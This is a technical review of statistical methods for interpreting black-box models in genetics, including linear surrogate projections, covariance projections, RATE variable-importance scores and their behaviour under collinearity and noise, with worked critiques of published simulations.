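Real inputs are rarely uniform on a sphere. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) analyse inputs that vary much more in p₀ directions than in the rest, with a target that depends only on those p₀ directions. The number of variables p then gives way to an effective dimension,

max(p₀, p/r²),

where r² is the variance in the strong directions divided by the variance in the others. With 2,000 variables, 20 strong directions and r² = 100, the effective dimension is 20. Its square is 400, so 500 observations might be enough to learn a quadratic function. The theorem holds only in the limit of large dimensions, so this is a rough guide.

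Their experiment with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of clothing, supports this. Kernel methods were about as accurate as a two-layer neural network, and only the linear fit was less accurate. The theorem for spheres would have restricted the kernel methods to linear functions, because each image has 784 pixels and 784² (about 615,000) is far more than the number of images. When Ghorbani and colleagues added noise that made the images vary more evenly in all directions, the kernel methods lost accuracy much faster than the network did. *On information plus noise kernel random matrices* (2010) provides further support. It shows that, for a Gaussian kernel, adding high-dimensional noise to a signal leaves the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix close to those of the signal alone. Any curvature in those eigenvectors can therefore survive the noise.

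Genotypes have structure of this kind because people share ancestors and neighbouring SNPs are correlated. El Karoui suggests checking whether the linear theory is relevant by plotting the squared lengths ‖xᵢ‖²/p and the inner products xᵢ·xⱼ/p. The lengths should cluster around a single value and the inner products around zero. Full siblings fail this check because xᵢ·xⱼ/p is around 0.5 for their standardized genotypes.

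The theory also doesn't guarantee that a surrogate describes a trained neural network accurately. If the target is a single hidden unit, a network with one unit can learn it from roughly p·log(p) observations, whereas a kernel method still has substantial error when the number of observations is any polynomial in p. So a network trained on a few thousand people could be strongly non-linear even though its surrogate fits the sample perfectly.

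### The kernel-regression simulations

Crawford and colleagues tested their 2015 method, Bayesian approximate kernel regression, on simulated traits, mice and human diseases. Each simulated dataset has 500 people and 2,000 SNPs, and genetic effects explain 60% of the trait's variance. Of the 50 SNPs that affect the trait, 25 have additive effects and the other 25 act through their 300 pairwise products. These products account for 80% of the genetic variance in one scenario and 20% in the other, with 100 datasets for each.

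The table gives the mean squared prediction error. The support vector machine, a standard non-linear method, uses a Gaussian kernel.

| Method | 80% interactions | 20% interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian ridge regression | 1.81 | 1.83 |
| Bayesian lasso | 1.68 | 1.51 |
| Linear mixed model | 1.61 | 1.43 |
| Support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Kernel regression, h from 0.5 to 5 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
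| Kernel regression, h = 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The parameter h sets the kernel's width, but it is unclear how. Crawford and colleagues write the kernel as exp(−h‖u − v‖²), in which a larger h makes the kernel narrower, yet they describe h = 0.01 as undersmoothed and larger values as smooth. The formula, taken literally, would also make the kernel matrix practically the identity at every value of h they tested, because two unrelated people with 2,000 standardized SNPs have a squared distance of about 4,000. The software presumably scales the distances differently.

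The new method looks far better than the linear ones, but it also makes linear predictions, X\*β̃, for new people with genotypes X\*. Crawford and colleagues present this as an advantage because the analyst doesn't have to evaluate the kernel again for each new sample. As in the 2018 prediction test, interactions can't explain a linear predictor's lead, so the lead must come from how the method shrinks or scales its coefficients. The support vector machine, which can use interactions, did worse.

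The errors of the three competing linear methods also look too high. The simulated noise has variance 1, so an average error of 0.72 is possible only if Crawford and colleagues rescaled the trait. If they rescaled it to variance 1, predicting the mean for everyone would give an error of about 1, and all three linear methods did worse than that. The standard deviations of their errors across datasets were between 1.2 and 1.8, compared with about 0.2 for the kernel regression. A ridge regression with enough shrinkage shouldn't do much worse than predicting the mean, so these results suggest that the linear methods were poorly tuned. The amount of shrinkage alone might explain most of the gap in error.

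Even an error of 0.72 is hard to explain. The standard large-sample formula gives an error of about 0.92 for the best possible ridge regression with 500 people, if the 2,000 SNPs are independent and all the genetic effects are additive. Correlated SNPs or a different scaling of the trait could account for the difference.

Crawford and colleagues also ranked the SNPs by the size of their coefficients and counted how many of the 50 relevant ones came near the top. With h between 0.5 and 5, their method found more of the relevant SNPs than the competing linear methods in both scenarios, at the same false positive rate. This result is better evidence for the coefficients than the prediction errors are, since a ranking doesn't depend on the coefficients' overall scale.

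### Mice and human diseases

The mouse data cover 129 traits in about 2,000 animals with roughly 10,000 SNPs. For each trait, Crawford and colleagues split the animals in half 50 times, each time training on one half and predicting the other. The average errors were 0.880 for the kernel regression, 0.911 for the support vector machine, 1.136 for the linear mixed model, 1.170 for Bayesian ridge regression and 1.172 for the Bayesian lasso. The kernel regression, with h = 1, was best for 93% of the traits and the support vector machine for the rest.

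Crawford and colleagues attribute the result to interactions and to relatedness among the mice. They divided each trait's variance into additive effects, pairwise interactions, three-way interactions, and the effect of sharing a cage. Additive effects were very rarely the largest component, and for 24 traits three-way interactions explained more variance than either additive effects or pairwise interactions. But X\*β̃ contains no three-way interactions, so they can't directly explain why it outperformed the competing linear models. Relatedness is a more plausible explanation, because a linear function of 10,000 SNPs can identify families, and a model trained on a mouse's relatives can predict whatever the family shares, including non-additive effects and perhaps the effect of a shared cage.

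A direct test of the surrogate would compare X\*β̃ with the kernel model's own predictions for the same held-out animals. The comparison with the support vector machine can't replace this test, because the support vector machine is a separately trained model.

The human data come from the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium and include about 14,000 people with one of seven diseases, 3,000 shared controls and 450,000 SNPs. To find regions of the genome associated with each disease, Crawford and colleagues scored each SNP by the share of posterior draws in which the absolute value of its coefficient exceeded a cut-off. They set a threshold for each disease by shuffling the case labels 20 times, aiming for a 5% chance of any false positive. With only 20 shuffles, such a threshold is imprecise because it depends on the one or two most extreme results.

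Crawford and colleagues found 29 regions, including 12 for type 1 diabetes, 8 for Crohn's disease and none for bipolar disorder. The consortium's original study had listed 14 of these as strongly associated, and other analyses of the same data had reported 3 more. They count the remaining 12 as new, although their summary table shows only 11. One of the new regions, for Crohn's disease, lies near *DLG5*, a gene that earlier work had linked to a form of the disease. The method missed 6 regions from the original study's list.

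The overlap with known regions suggests that the coefficients reflect real associations, even with nearly a hundred times as many SNPs as people for each disease. Shuffling the labels tests for association without requiring the surrogate to be accurate, because the shuffled data go through the same projection. The disease results therefore support using the coefficients to detect associated regions, but they don't test whether the coefficients give the right effect sizes.

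## Correlated variables and alternatives to the pseudoinverse

Even when observations far outnumber variables, the effect size analog can be unstable if some variables nearly duplicate others, as neighbouring SNPs and neighbouring pixels in an image often do.

### Near-duplicates

Take two variables with variance 1 and correlation 0.999, in a sample so large that chance plays no role. If the black box has learned f = x₁, the coefficients are (1, 0). Suppose it has instead learned f = x₁ + r, where r is a small non-linear remainder with a covariance of 0.002 with x₁ and 0 with x₂. The least-squares equations then give the sum and the difference of the coefficients separately:

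β̃₁ + β̃₂ = Cov(x₁ + x₂, f)/1.999 = 2.001/1.999 ≈ 1

β̃₁ − β̃₂ = Cov(x₁ − x₂, f)/0.001 = 0.003/0.001 = 3

A remainder with only 0.2% of the variance of f changes the coefficients to about (2, −1). The covariances of f with the two variables barely change, from 1 and 0.999 to 1.002 and 0.999.

The singular values of X explain the difference. With 5,000 observations, they are about 100 for the observation pattern that follows x₁ + x₂ and 2.2 for the one that follows x₁ − x₂. The pseudoinverse divides by these values, so a given amount of the second pattern in **f** adds 45 times as much to the coefficients as the same amount of the first.

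By Stein's lemma, (2, −1) are the correct average derivatives if the inputs are jointly normal. But each describes a change in one variable with the other held fixed, and the data contain almost no such changes. The difference x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.045, so raising x₁ alone by one unit shifts that difference by 22 standard deviations.

Collecting more data doesn't help, because the covariance of 0.002 is a property of the population. Winship and Western (2016) point out that in regression generally, collinearity makes estimates more sensitive to small errors in the model. A bigger sample doesn't fix this, though it does reduce the large standard errors that researchers usually worry about. *Revisiting Multicollinearity* (Favero, 2016) raises the same concern about correlated predictors with non-linear effects, which surrogates usually have to deal with. The economist Komlos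 adds that collinearity combined with measurement error can inflate coefficients by more than it inflates their standard errors. This inflation affects conclusions about the trait more than the surrogate's description of the black box, since the surrogate and the black box use the same recorded values.

Sampling error adds to the problem in smaller samples. If the remainder has variance 0.1 and behaves like independent noise, each coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.32 with 500 observations, compared with 0.014 if the two variables were uncorrelated.

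When two columns are identical, the second singular value is zero, so the pseudoinverse splits the coefficient equally between them. For f = x₁, the coefficients are (1, 0) at any correlation below 1 and jump to (0.5, 0.5) at exactly 1. With k identical columns, each gets 1/k of the coefficient that one column would get alone. *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models* gives the same rule for ridge regression, where it holds approximately if the penalty is small. A SNP with 19 exact copies therefore keeps a twentieth of its coefficient, and can rank below a SNP that has a tenth of its effect and no copies.

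### Truncation and ridge penalties

In their 2018 paper, Crawford and colleagues mention that analysts could use other projections, but leave open which ones are robust. One option is truncation, which treats small singular values as zero. In the example, this removes the x₁ − x₂ pattern.

Ridge regression shrinks patterns with small singular values instead of removing them. The pseudoinverse multiplies a pattern with singular value s by 1/s, while ridge regression multiplies it by s/(s² + λ), where λ is the penalty. *Exploring the Link Between Additive Heritability and Prediction Accuracy* explains that the penalty adds a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. The penalty also corresponds to a normal prior on the coefficients.

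The table applies these methods, and the covariance projection that Ish-Horowicz and colleagues propose, to the two functions above.

| Method | f = x₁ | f = x₁ + r |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | (1, 0) | (2.00, −1.00) |
| Ridge, λ = 0.001n | (0.75, 0.25) | (1.25, −0.25) |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01n | (0.54, 0.45) | (0.63, 0.36) |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1n | (0.48, 0.47) | (0.49, 0.46) |
| Truncation | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |
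| Covariance projection | (1.00, 1.00) | (1.00, 1.00) |

Truncation and the larger ridge penalties stabilize the coefficients, but the coefficients then no longer show which of the two variables the black box uses. A coefficient of 0.5 is half of the variables' combined effect. The two coefficients sum to nearly 1 in every row except the last, so an analyst could report that sum as the effect of raising both variables by one unit.

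Truncation can also discard an effect that the black box has learned. If the black box has learned f = 2x₁ − 2x₂, its output depends only on the difference x₁ − x₂, which truncation removes, so both coefficients and the fidelity are zero.

Ish-Horowicz and colleagues object to penalties because choosing one isn't always straightforward. The usual approach, picking the penalty with the smallest prediction error on new observations, works poorly here. For f = x₁ + r, the fidelity of (2, −1) is higher than that of (0.5, 0.5), but by less than half a percentage point. With plenty of data, the usual approach would therefore select almost no penalty. An analyst who wants stable coefficients has to choose the penalty for that purpose and accept slightly lower fidelity.

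### The covariance projection

For their neural networks, Ish-Horowicz and colleagues replace the pseudoinverse with the sample covariance between each variable and the fitted values,

cⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, **f**).

This requires no matrix inversion or penalty. Near-duplicate variables get nearly equal values, and adding another copy of a variable leaves the existing values unchanged.

However, these numbers are not the coefficients of a linear surrogate. In the example, using them as coefficients gives x₁ + x₂, which is about twice f. They also don't measure the effect of changing one variable while holding the others constant, even when the black box is linear and the variables aren't exact duplicates. If f = x₁, the covariance for x₂ is 0.999, although changing x₂ alone has no effect on f.

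A covariance also has different units from a regression slope, because it equals the slope of a one-variable regression multiplied by that variable's variance. If two independent variants each raise f by 1 per copy, and a person's two copies are independent, the covariance with f is 0.5 for a variant with frequency 0.5 and 0.095 for one with frequency 0.05. Standardizing the variables reduces this gap but doesn't remove it.

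For standardized variables, the two projections have a simple relationship:

cⱼ = β̃ⱼ + Σₖ ρⱼₖβ̃ₖ,

where the sum runs over the other variables and ρⱼₖ is the correlation between variables j and k. A covariance thus adds to each variable's own coefficient a share of the coefficients of its correlates. For x₁ in the example, this is 2.0005 − 0.999 × 0.9995 = 1.002. The relationship holds even when there are more variables than observations. It also works in reverse, since anyone who has X and the covariances can compute the pseudoinverse coefficients. The two projections therefore contain the same information about **f**.

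The supplement to the network paper claims that ranking variables by covariance gives the same order as ranking them by the p-values of separate t-tests. This is correct for the absolute covariances of standardized variables. Without standardization it can fail, because the t-test depends on the correlation. A variable with standard deviation 10 and correlation 0.1 with **f** has a larger covariance than one with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5, but ranks below it in the t-tests. With standardized genotypes, the covariance projection amounts to a standard one-SNP-at-a-time analysis that uses the black box's fitted values in place of the trait.

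### The collinearity simulation

The supplement also compares the covariance projection with least squares on simulated data. Each dataset has 5,000 observations of two standard normal variables, and the outcome is

y = 2x₁ − 2x₂ + ε,

where ε is noise with variance 1. The correlation between the variables is 0 in one scenario and 0.999 in the other, with 100 repetitions of each. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues report that both methods recover the effects when the variables are uncorrelated. In the collinear scenario, they describe the least-squares estimates as unstable and the covariances as accurate, on the grounds that the total effect is 2 − 2 = 0.

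Standard formulas give the averages and standard deviations to expect if each repetition draws new data.

| Correlation | Least squares, average | SD | Covariance, average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −2) | 0.014 | (2, −2) | 0.051 |
| 0.999 | (2, −2) | 0.32 | (0.002, −0.002) | 0.014 |

Collinearity makes the least squares estimates about 22 times as variable, but they still average 2 and −2. These values are more than six standard deviations from zero, so both estimates should have the right sign in almost every repetition. The covariances are stable because they are close to zero, and they would usually fail to show that the outcome depends on x₁ − x₂. They can be called accurate only if the target is the effect of raising both variables together.

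The simulation also applies both methods directly to a noisy, linear outcome. It therefore doesn't test them on a black box's fitted values that contain a non-linear remainder, where the case for the covariance projection is stronger.

### When do two functions have the same covariances?

Ish-Horowicz and colleagues claim that two functions have the same covariance projection if and only if they differ by a constant. Their proof is that adding a constant doesn't change a covariance, which establishes the "if" but not the "only if".

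The four-observation table, where x₁ and x₂ take the values −1 and 1 in every combination, provides a counterexample. The covariances of f = 2x₁ with x₁ and x₂ are (8/3, 0), because the sample covariance divides by n − 1 = 3. The function f = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ has the same covariances because x₁x₂ is orthogonal to both variables. The two functions differ by 3x₁x₂, which is not constant.

As with the pseudoinverse on centred columns, the correct condition is that the difference between the fitted values is orthogonal to every column. Only constant differences satisfy this condition when the centred matrix has rank n − 1, which requires at least n − 1 variables. The smallest network simulation has 3,000 observations and 100 variables, so the differences that satisfy it span at least 2,900 dimensions.

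Switching to covariances therefore doesn't recover any interaction that the pseudoinverse misses.

### Weights and activation patterns

Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they train linear models to predict a mental state from brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a model's *weights*, which combine the recordings into a prediction, from its *activation pattern*, which describes how strongly the predicted signal appears in each recording. For a model with one output, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariances between the recordings and the output.

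Their simplest example has two sensors. The first records a signal s plus a disturbance d, such as a heartbeat, and the second records only d:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

The best prediction of s is x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1). The second sensor contains none of the signal, but it has a large weight because it cancels the disturbance. If s and d are independent and s has variance 1, the sensors' covariances with the prediction are (1, 0).

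Such sensors can even get larger weights than sensors that contain the signal. In another example, the average recording differs between two conditions only at the first sensor, but the best linear classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. The classifier's output correlates with the condition at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone and 0.04 for the second.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors and a known signal pattern. The weights of an unpenalized logistic regression correlated only 0.44 with that pattern. A lasso-type penalty raised the correlation to 0.65, and a ridge-type penalty raised it to 0.76. Activation patterns and plain covariances with the condition reached 0.96 to 0.99. Penalties therefore brought the weights closer to the true pattern, but not close enough to locate the signal.

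For ordinary least squares, Haufe and colleagues prove that the activation pattern is proportional to the covariances between each variable and the target. When the target is **f**, the effect size analog X†**f** contains the weights, and the covariance projection gives the activation pattern up to scale. With a ridge penalty, this proportionality is no longer exact.

Whether weights or covariances are more useful depends on what the analyst wants to know. Haufe and colleagues want to find where a signal occurs in the brain, so a weight on a noise-cancelling sensor misleads them. Someone studying the black box itself may need that weight, because changing x₂ changes the output. Covariances can also be large for variables that the black box ignores.

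| Black box | Weights (pseudoinverse) | Covariances |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ − x₂, with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| f = x₁, with x₂ unused but correlated at 0.9 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) |

In both rows, the weights, not the covariances, describe the black box correctly. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that activation patterns also highlight correlates of the signal, but consider this acceptable because such correlates depend statistically on it. This is a serious drawback for a geneticist trying to find a causal variant among correlated neighbours. Covariances can also be largest at a sensor with a strong artefact that is only slightly related to the target. Haufe and colleagues suggest looking at correlations instead in that case.

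### Covariances for local surrogates

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to local surrogates. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a local linear surrogate, for example with LIME. It then calculates the covariance between each variable and the surrogate's output, giving more weight to observations near the input of interest, and divides it by the variance of that output.

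In their worked example, s₁, s₂ and d are independent, and the variables are

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d.

The outcome is the sign of s₁s₂, which a model can compute from (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). A global surrogate of this product is useless because all its coefficients and covariances are zero in the population. Local slopes are informative, but x₃ usually has a non-zero slope because the model uses it to remove d. The slopes always satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance of x₃ with the local surrogate is the variance of d times this sum, so PatternLocal assigns x₃ a value of zero.

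Gjølbye and colleagues say that this holds for any neighbourhood that weights all directions equally, but their calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a narrow neighbourhood of this kind, the three variables are almost uncorrelated and have nearly equal variances. The covariances are then almost proportional to the slopes, so x₃ gets a non-zero value again. The method therefore needs a neighbourhood wide enough to preserve the correlations but narrow enough for the linear surrogate to be accurate. PatternLocal consistently outperformed the other methods in their experiments on images with known informative pixels, where they tuned such settings on separate validation data.

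### Sharing out the fidelity

Other measures fall between joint coefficients and one-at-a-time covariances. *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (Chang and Chen, 2025) reviews several, including *general dominance*, which is the same as the Shapley value from game theory. It averages how much a variable improves the fit when added to each possible subset of the other variables, giving every subset size equal weight. For a surrogate, the values for all the variables add up to its fidelity.

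With two variables, the general dominance of x₁ is the average of its R² alone and the R² it adds to a regression on x₂. For the near-duplicates with f = x₁, the values are 0.501 and 0.499. If the remainder r has the smallest variance consistent with its covariances, the values change only to 0.503 and 0.497. In the sensor example, if s and d have equal variances, the signal sensor gets 0.75 and the noise-cancelling sensor 0.25. The unused variable with a correlation of 0.9 gets 0.405, so general dominance still gives credit to variables that are only correlated with those the model uses.

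General dominance has no sign, so it can rank variables but can't replace an effect size. It also requires fitting 2ᵖ − 1 regressions for p variables, or about 34 million for 25 variables. Chang and Chen study faster approximations, of which the best known is Johnson's *relative weight*. Johnson's method replaces the variables with the closest set of uncorrelated ones, measures how much each new variable contributes to the fit, and divides that contribution among the original variables according to their squared correlations with the new one. With two variables, relative weight equals general dominance.

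## From coefficients to a ranking of variables

An analyst with thousands of coefficients usually wants to know which variables to examine further. The simplest approach is to sort the coefficients by absolute size, but this ignores uncertainty. A coefficient of 0.3 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.5 is weaker evidence of an effect than a coefficient of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The order also depends on the units of the variables, and sorting doesn't provide a cutoff. Crawford and his co-authors have proposed two scores that use the whole posterior distribution of the coefficients.

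### Counting draws above a cut-off

The first is the score from the 2015 disease analysis, the share of posterior draws in which |β̃ⱼ| exceeds a cut-off c. It is called the *posterior probability of association analog*, after the posterior inclusion probability, which is a standard quantity in Bayesian models that allow coefficients to be exactly zero and is estimated by the share of draws in which a coefficient isn't zero. The effect size analog needs a cut-off because, as Crawford and colleagues noted in 2018, the projection doesn't always preserve sparse solutions. Even a variable with no effect on the black box's output usually gets a small non-zero coefficient in every draw.

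The ranking can depend heavily on c. Suppose coefficients A and B have normal posteriors, A with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.05, and B with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3.

| Cut-off c | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

With the higher cut-off, B ranks first despite its mean of zero, because a wide posterior has more draws far from its centre. Shuffling the outcomes, as in that analysis, shows how high the scores get by chance, but it doesn't determine c. The 2018 paper criticizes many rules based on the size of coefficients for their arbitrary thresholds and for ignoring how the variables depend on one another.

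### The divergence behind RATE

The 2018 alternative is RATE, short for "relative centrality". It measures how much the joint posterior of the other coefficients would change if the analyst learned that coefficient j is zero. Writing β̃₋ⱼ for all the coefficients except the jth, the calculation starts from a Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KLDⱼ = ∫ p(β̃₋ⱼ) log[p(β̃₋ⱼ) / p(β̃₋ⱼ | β̃ⱼ = 0)] dβ̃₋ⱼ,

which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Dividing by the total gives shares that sum to one:

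RATEⱼ = KLDⱼ / (KLD₁ + … + KLDₚ).

If all variables were equally important, each share would be 1/p. Crawford and colleagues therefore treat variables with shares above 1/p as candidates for association.

For a normal posterior with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the integral has a closed form. Let σⱼ² be the variance of β̃ⱼ and cⱼ the vector of its covariances with the other coefficients. Learning that β̃ⱼ = 0 moves the mean of the others by −cⱼμⱼ/σⱼ² and reduces their covariance matrix from Σ₋ⱼ to Σ₋ⱼ − cⱼcⱼᵀ/σⱼ². Writing Λ₋ⱼ for the inverse of the reduced matrix, the standard formula for the divergence between two normal distributions gives

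KLDⱼ = ½[tr(Σ₋ⱼΛ₋ⱼ) − log|Σ₋ⱼΛ₋ⱼ| − (p − 1) + δⱼμⱼ²],

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and |·| is the determinant. The factor δⱼ = cⱼᵀΛ₋ⱼcⱼ/σⱼ⁴ measures how closely coefficient j is tied to the others.

The formula becomes easier to read with Rⱼ², the share of the posterior variance of β̃ⱼ that a linear function of the other coefficients predicts. Setting oⱼ = Rⱼ²/(1 − Rⱼ²), the factor δⱼ equals oⱼ/σⱼ², and

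KLDⱼ = ½[oⱼ − log(1 + oⱼ) + oⱼμⱼ²/σⱼ²].

The first two terms come from the reduced covariance and the last from the shift in the mean. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues drop the first two because they consider them nearly equal across variables in datasets with many variables. This leaves

KLDⱼ ≈ δⱼμⱼ²/2.

The approximate score is half the squared ratio of the coefficient's mean to its standard deviation, multiplied by oⱼ. The dropped terms matter little for a coefficient many standard deviations from zero, but they make up most of the divergence for one near zero, so dropping them can reorder the lower part of the ranking.

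### A strong coefficient with a score of zero

If a coefficient is independent of the others, oⱼ is zero and so is its score, however large the coefficient. In an example with three coefficients of standard deviation 1, the first has mean 10 and is independent of the other two, which each have mean 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The RATE shares are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Crawford and colleagues interpret a divergence of zero as meaning that a variable is "not a key explanatory variable relative to others", which is clearly wrong for the first variable here. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues write that RATE still identifies an associated variable that does not notably covary with others, but this contradicts their own formula.

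Variables are rarely exactly independent, and the effect is usually more gradual. If the posterior covariance is that of ordinary linear regression with standardized columns and noise variance τ², the approximate score is nμⱼ²Rⱼ²/(2τ²), and Rⱼ² is also the share of variable j's variance that the other variables predict. If two variants have the same mean coefficient, but their neighbours predict 90% of one's variance and 10% of the other's, the first scores nine times as high.

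Crawford and colleagues present this sensitivity to covariation as a strength, because they want to find variants whose associations come partly from their relationships with other variants. With a Gaussian process, however, δⱼ contains almost no information about the trait. Given τ², the posterior covariance of **f** is K − K(K + τ²I)⁻¹K, which doesn't involve the outcomes y, so Σ and δⱼ don't either. Shuffling the trait among the people would change δⱼ only through the estimate of τ². An interaction between two variants can therefore affect their scores only by changing their mean coefficients. In the neural network, the outcomes do influence δⱼ, because training determines the hidden features.

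### Covariance matrices without an inverse

The closed form requires an invertible Σ, but Σ is singular in the network simulation because the draws of the 100 coefficients span at most 16 dimensions. In general, the other 99 coefficients then determine β̃ⱼ exactly, so Rⱼ² is 1 and the divergence is infinite for every variable.

The same problem arises when variables outnumber observations, because every draw of X†**f** then lies in the row space of X. The problem affects all the main experiments in both papers. The Gaussian-process simulation has 5,747 variants and 2,938 people, and the plant data have 524 markers and 403 plants. The digit network has 128 random weights for 324 pixels. Only the small demonstration with 25 SNPs and 2,000 people is unaffected.

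The source code of the R function, *R/RATE.R*, gets finite scores by using a pseudoinverse of Σ, treating singular values below 10⁻¹⁰ as zero. It then solves a linear system for each variable. When the rank is below p, the solution generally reduces to the jth diagonal entry of the pseudoinverse, and the score is

½μⱼ²(Σ†)ⱼⱼ.

This is no longer a divergence, and it depends on the units of the variables. Suppose a single random weight w determines two coefficients, β̃ = (2w, w). Each coefficient determines the other, and both have the same ratio of mean to standard deviation. The rule gives them shares of 16/17 and 1/17. If the analyst changes the units of the first variable so that its coefficient is also w, the shares become equal.

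For a Gaussian process with fixed noise variance, standardized columns and more variables than observations, the diagonal entry is approximately

(Σ†)ⱼⱼ ≈ n/τ² + xⱼᵀK⁻¹xⱼ.

The first part is the same for every variable, while the second depends on the genotypes and the kernel. So RATE, as the R code computes it, ranks variants by their squared mean coefficients, with an adjustment that barely depends on the trait. The more the second part varies between variants, the more this ranking can differ from one based on coefficient size alone.

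Computing the scores is also slow. Crawford and colleagues report that computing time grows at least as fast as p³. In the network version it grows as p⁴, because the algorithm solves p separate systems of p − 1 equations. Ish-Horowicz and colleagues had difficulty with more than about 10,000 variables and suggest low-rank updates that would reduce the growth to p³. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues measured an average of 60 seconds for 500 variables and 1,000 observations on a cluster with 30 nodes. Their method, GOALS, which shifts one variable at a time and re-evaluates the model, took one second.

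Much of this work seems unnecessary. When Σ is invertible, δⱼ = (Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ − 1/σⱼ², so a single matrix inversion gives every δⱼ. Otherwise, a single pseudoinverse gives all the scores that the R code would compute.

### What the 1/p cut-off lets through

Since the shares sum to one, their average is 1/p. Unless all shares are equal, at least one variable exceeds the 1/p cut-off, even if the outcome is pure noise. Suppose that, for such an outcome, the mean coefficients behave like independent normal draws around zero with equal variances, and that δⱼ is the same for every variable. About 32% of the variables then have shares above 1/p. With 5,747 variants, that is roughly 1,800 false positives.

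When all the variables are noise, the fraction that the 1/p cut-off wrongly counts as important doesn't shrink as p grows. Winn-Nuñez and colleagues make a different objection, that 1/p approaches zero as p grows, so all variables would count as important in high dimensions. This isn't quite right, because the shares shrink too and can't all exceed their average, which is 1/p. The cut-off can also be too strict, because one very strong variable can take up most of the total and push moderately strong ones below 1/p, although the evidence for them hasn't changed.

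Crawford and colleagues anticipate some of this and suggest checking how uneven the shares are with

Δ = RATE₁·log(p·RATE₁) + … + RATEₚ·log(p·RATEₚ).

Δ is zero when all shares are equal. They convert it to a percentage, 1/(1 + Δ), which they call an effective sample size. A value of 50% would indicate at least one associated variable, and 95% would indicate hardly any. But under the noise assumptions above, Δ is about 0.73 when p is large, which gives 58%. Pure noise would therefore look much more like the 50% case than the 95% case.

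To show what happens when the null hypothesis holds, Crawford and colleagues simulate traits in which all 25 SNPs have an effect of 1. The shares are then much more even. But this simulation differs from noise, in which no variant has an effect. The overall level of the divergences could distinguish the two cases, but dividing by the total removes it.

A permutation check keeps that level. The analyst shuffles the outcomes, refits the model and compares the original unscaled divergences with the new ones. Crawford and colleagues plot unscaled divergences for permuted traits in their supplement, but they prefer 1/p as the cut-off because permutation takes a lot of computation with many markers. The extra computation seems worthwhile, since permutation is the only one of their checks that directly estimates how often noise produces a high score.

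They also suggest setting the top variable's coefficient to zero, recomputing the shares, and repeating until the remaining variables look equally important. In the 25-SNP demonstration, three causal variants explain 60% of the trait's variance. Removing these three evens out the shares, but removing three irrelevant variants does not.

Part of this pattern may come from the calculation. After removing a variable, *R/RATE.R* scores each remaining variable by the divergence from setting both its coefficient and the removed variable's coefficient to zero, so every score includes the removed variable's contribution. If the removed variable had a divergence of 100 and the three remaining variables had 1, 2 and 3, the new scores would be around 101, 102 and 103, and each share would be close to a third. The three variables' own divergences would instead give shares of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50.

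### Variables with an average coefficient of zero

The approximate score is proportional to μⱼ², so a variable with a mean coefficient of zero gets a share of zero, no matter how much the black box relies on it. This happens to both variables in the earlier example f = |x₁ + x₂|. Restoring the dropped terms wouldn't fix this, since they describe only the posterior covariance of the coefficients.

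Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that RATE, like their 2015 model, can't separate linear from non-linear effects, but they say it can detect variants with non-linear effects. It can do so only when those effects change the linear coefficients.

Winn-Nuñez and colleagues tested this with 2,000 observations of 25 standard normal variables, fitting a Gaussian process to 100 simulated datasets per scenario. In one scenario, six variables affected the outcome only through four pairwise products, which together explained 60% of its variance. They conclude that RATE can miss such variables because it uses a linear projection. For a pure-noise scenario, they note that shares of exactly 1/p rarely occur in practice.

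Squaring the slopes before averaging them avoids the cancellation. *Towards a Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Nonlinear Variable Selection with Theoretical Guarantees* uses the average squared partial derivative of f as its score and derives a posterior distribution for it. For f = x₁x₂ with independent standard normal inputs, the score is 1 for both variables, while both coefficients are zero.

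### Genetic simulations

For the main test of RATE, Crawford and colleagues simulated traits from real genotypes on chromosome 22, using 5,747 SNPs from 2,938 people. In each dataset, 30 randomly chosen SNPs had additive effects, and genetic effects explained 30% of the trait's variance. In half of the settings, 5 of these SNPs also interacted with the other 25, and the interactions accounted for half of the genetic variance. Some scenarios added population structure by having the first 5 or 10 principal components of the genotypes, which mostly reflect ancestry, explain another 30% of the trait's variance.

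They compared RATE with a separate regression for each SNP, the lasso, the elastic net (a mixture of lasso and ridge penalties) and a standard Bayesian variable selection model, on 100 datasets per setting. The single-SNP regressions ranked the causal variants best when there was no population structure, with RATE doing about as well, but RATE was consistently the best when there was structure. The table shows the percentage of causal variants that passed each method's cut-off when five principal components affected the trait.

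| Method and cut-off | Half interactions | Additive only |
|---|---|---|
| RATE above 1/p | 72% | 78% |
| Bayesian inclusion probability above 0.5 | 24% | 37% |
| Single-SNP p-value below 8.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 32% | 46% |

These percentages don't compare the methods at equal error rates. The p-value cut-off is a Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%, while 1/p sets no such limit. Crawford and colleagues mention possibly "slightly more false positives" in the scenarios without structure, but the increase could be considerable. If 10% of the non-causal variants also passed, there would be 572 false positives for about 22 true ones.

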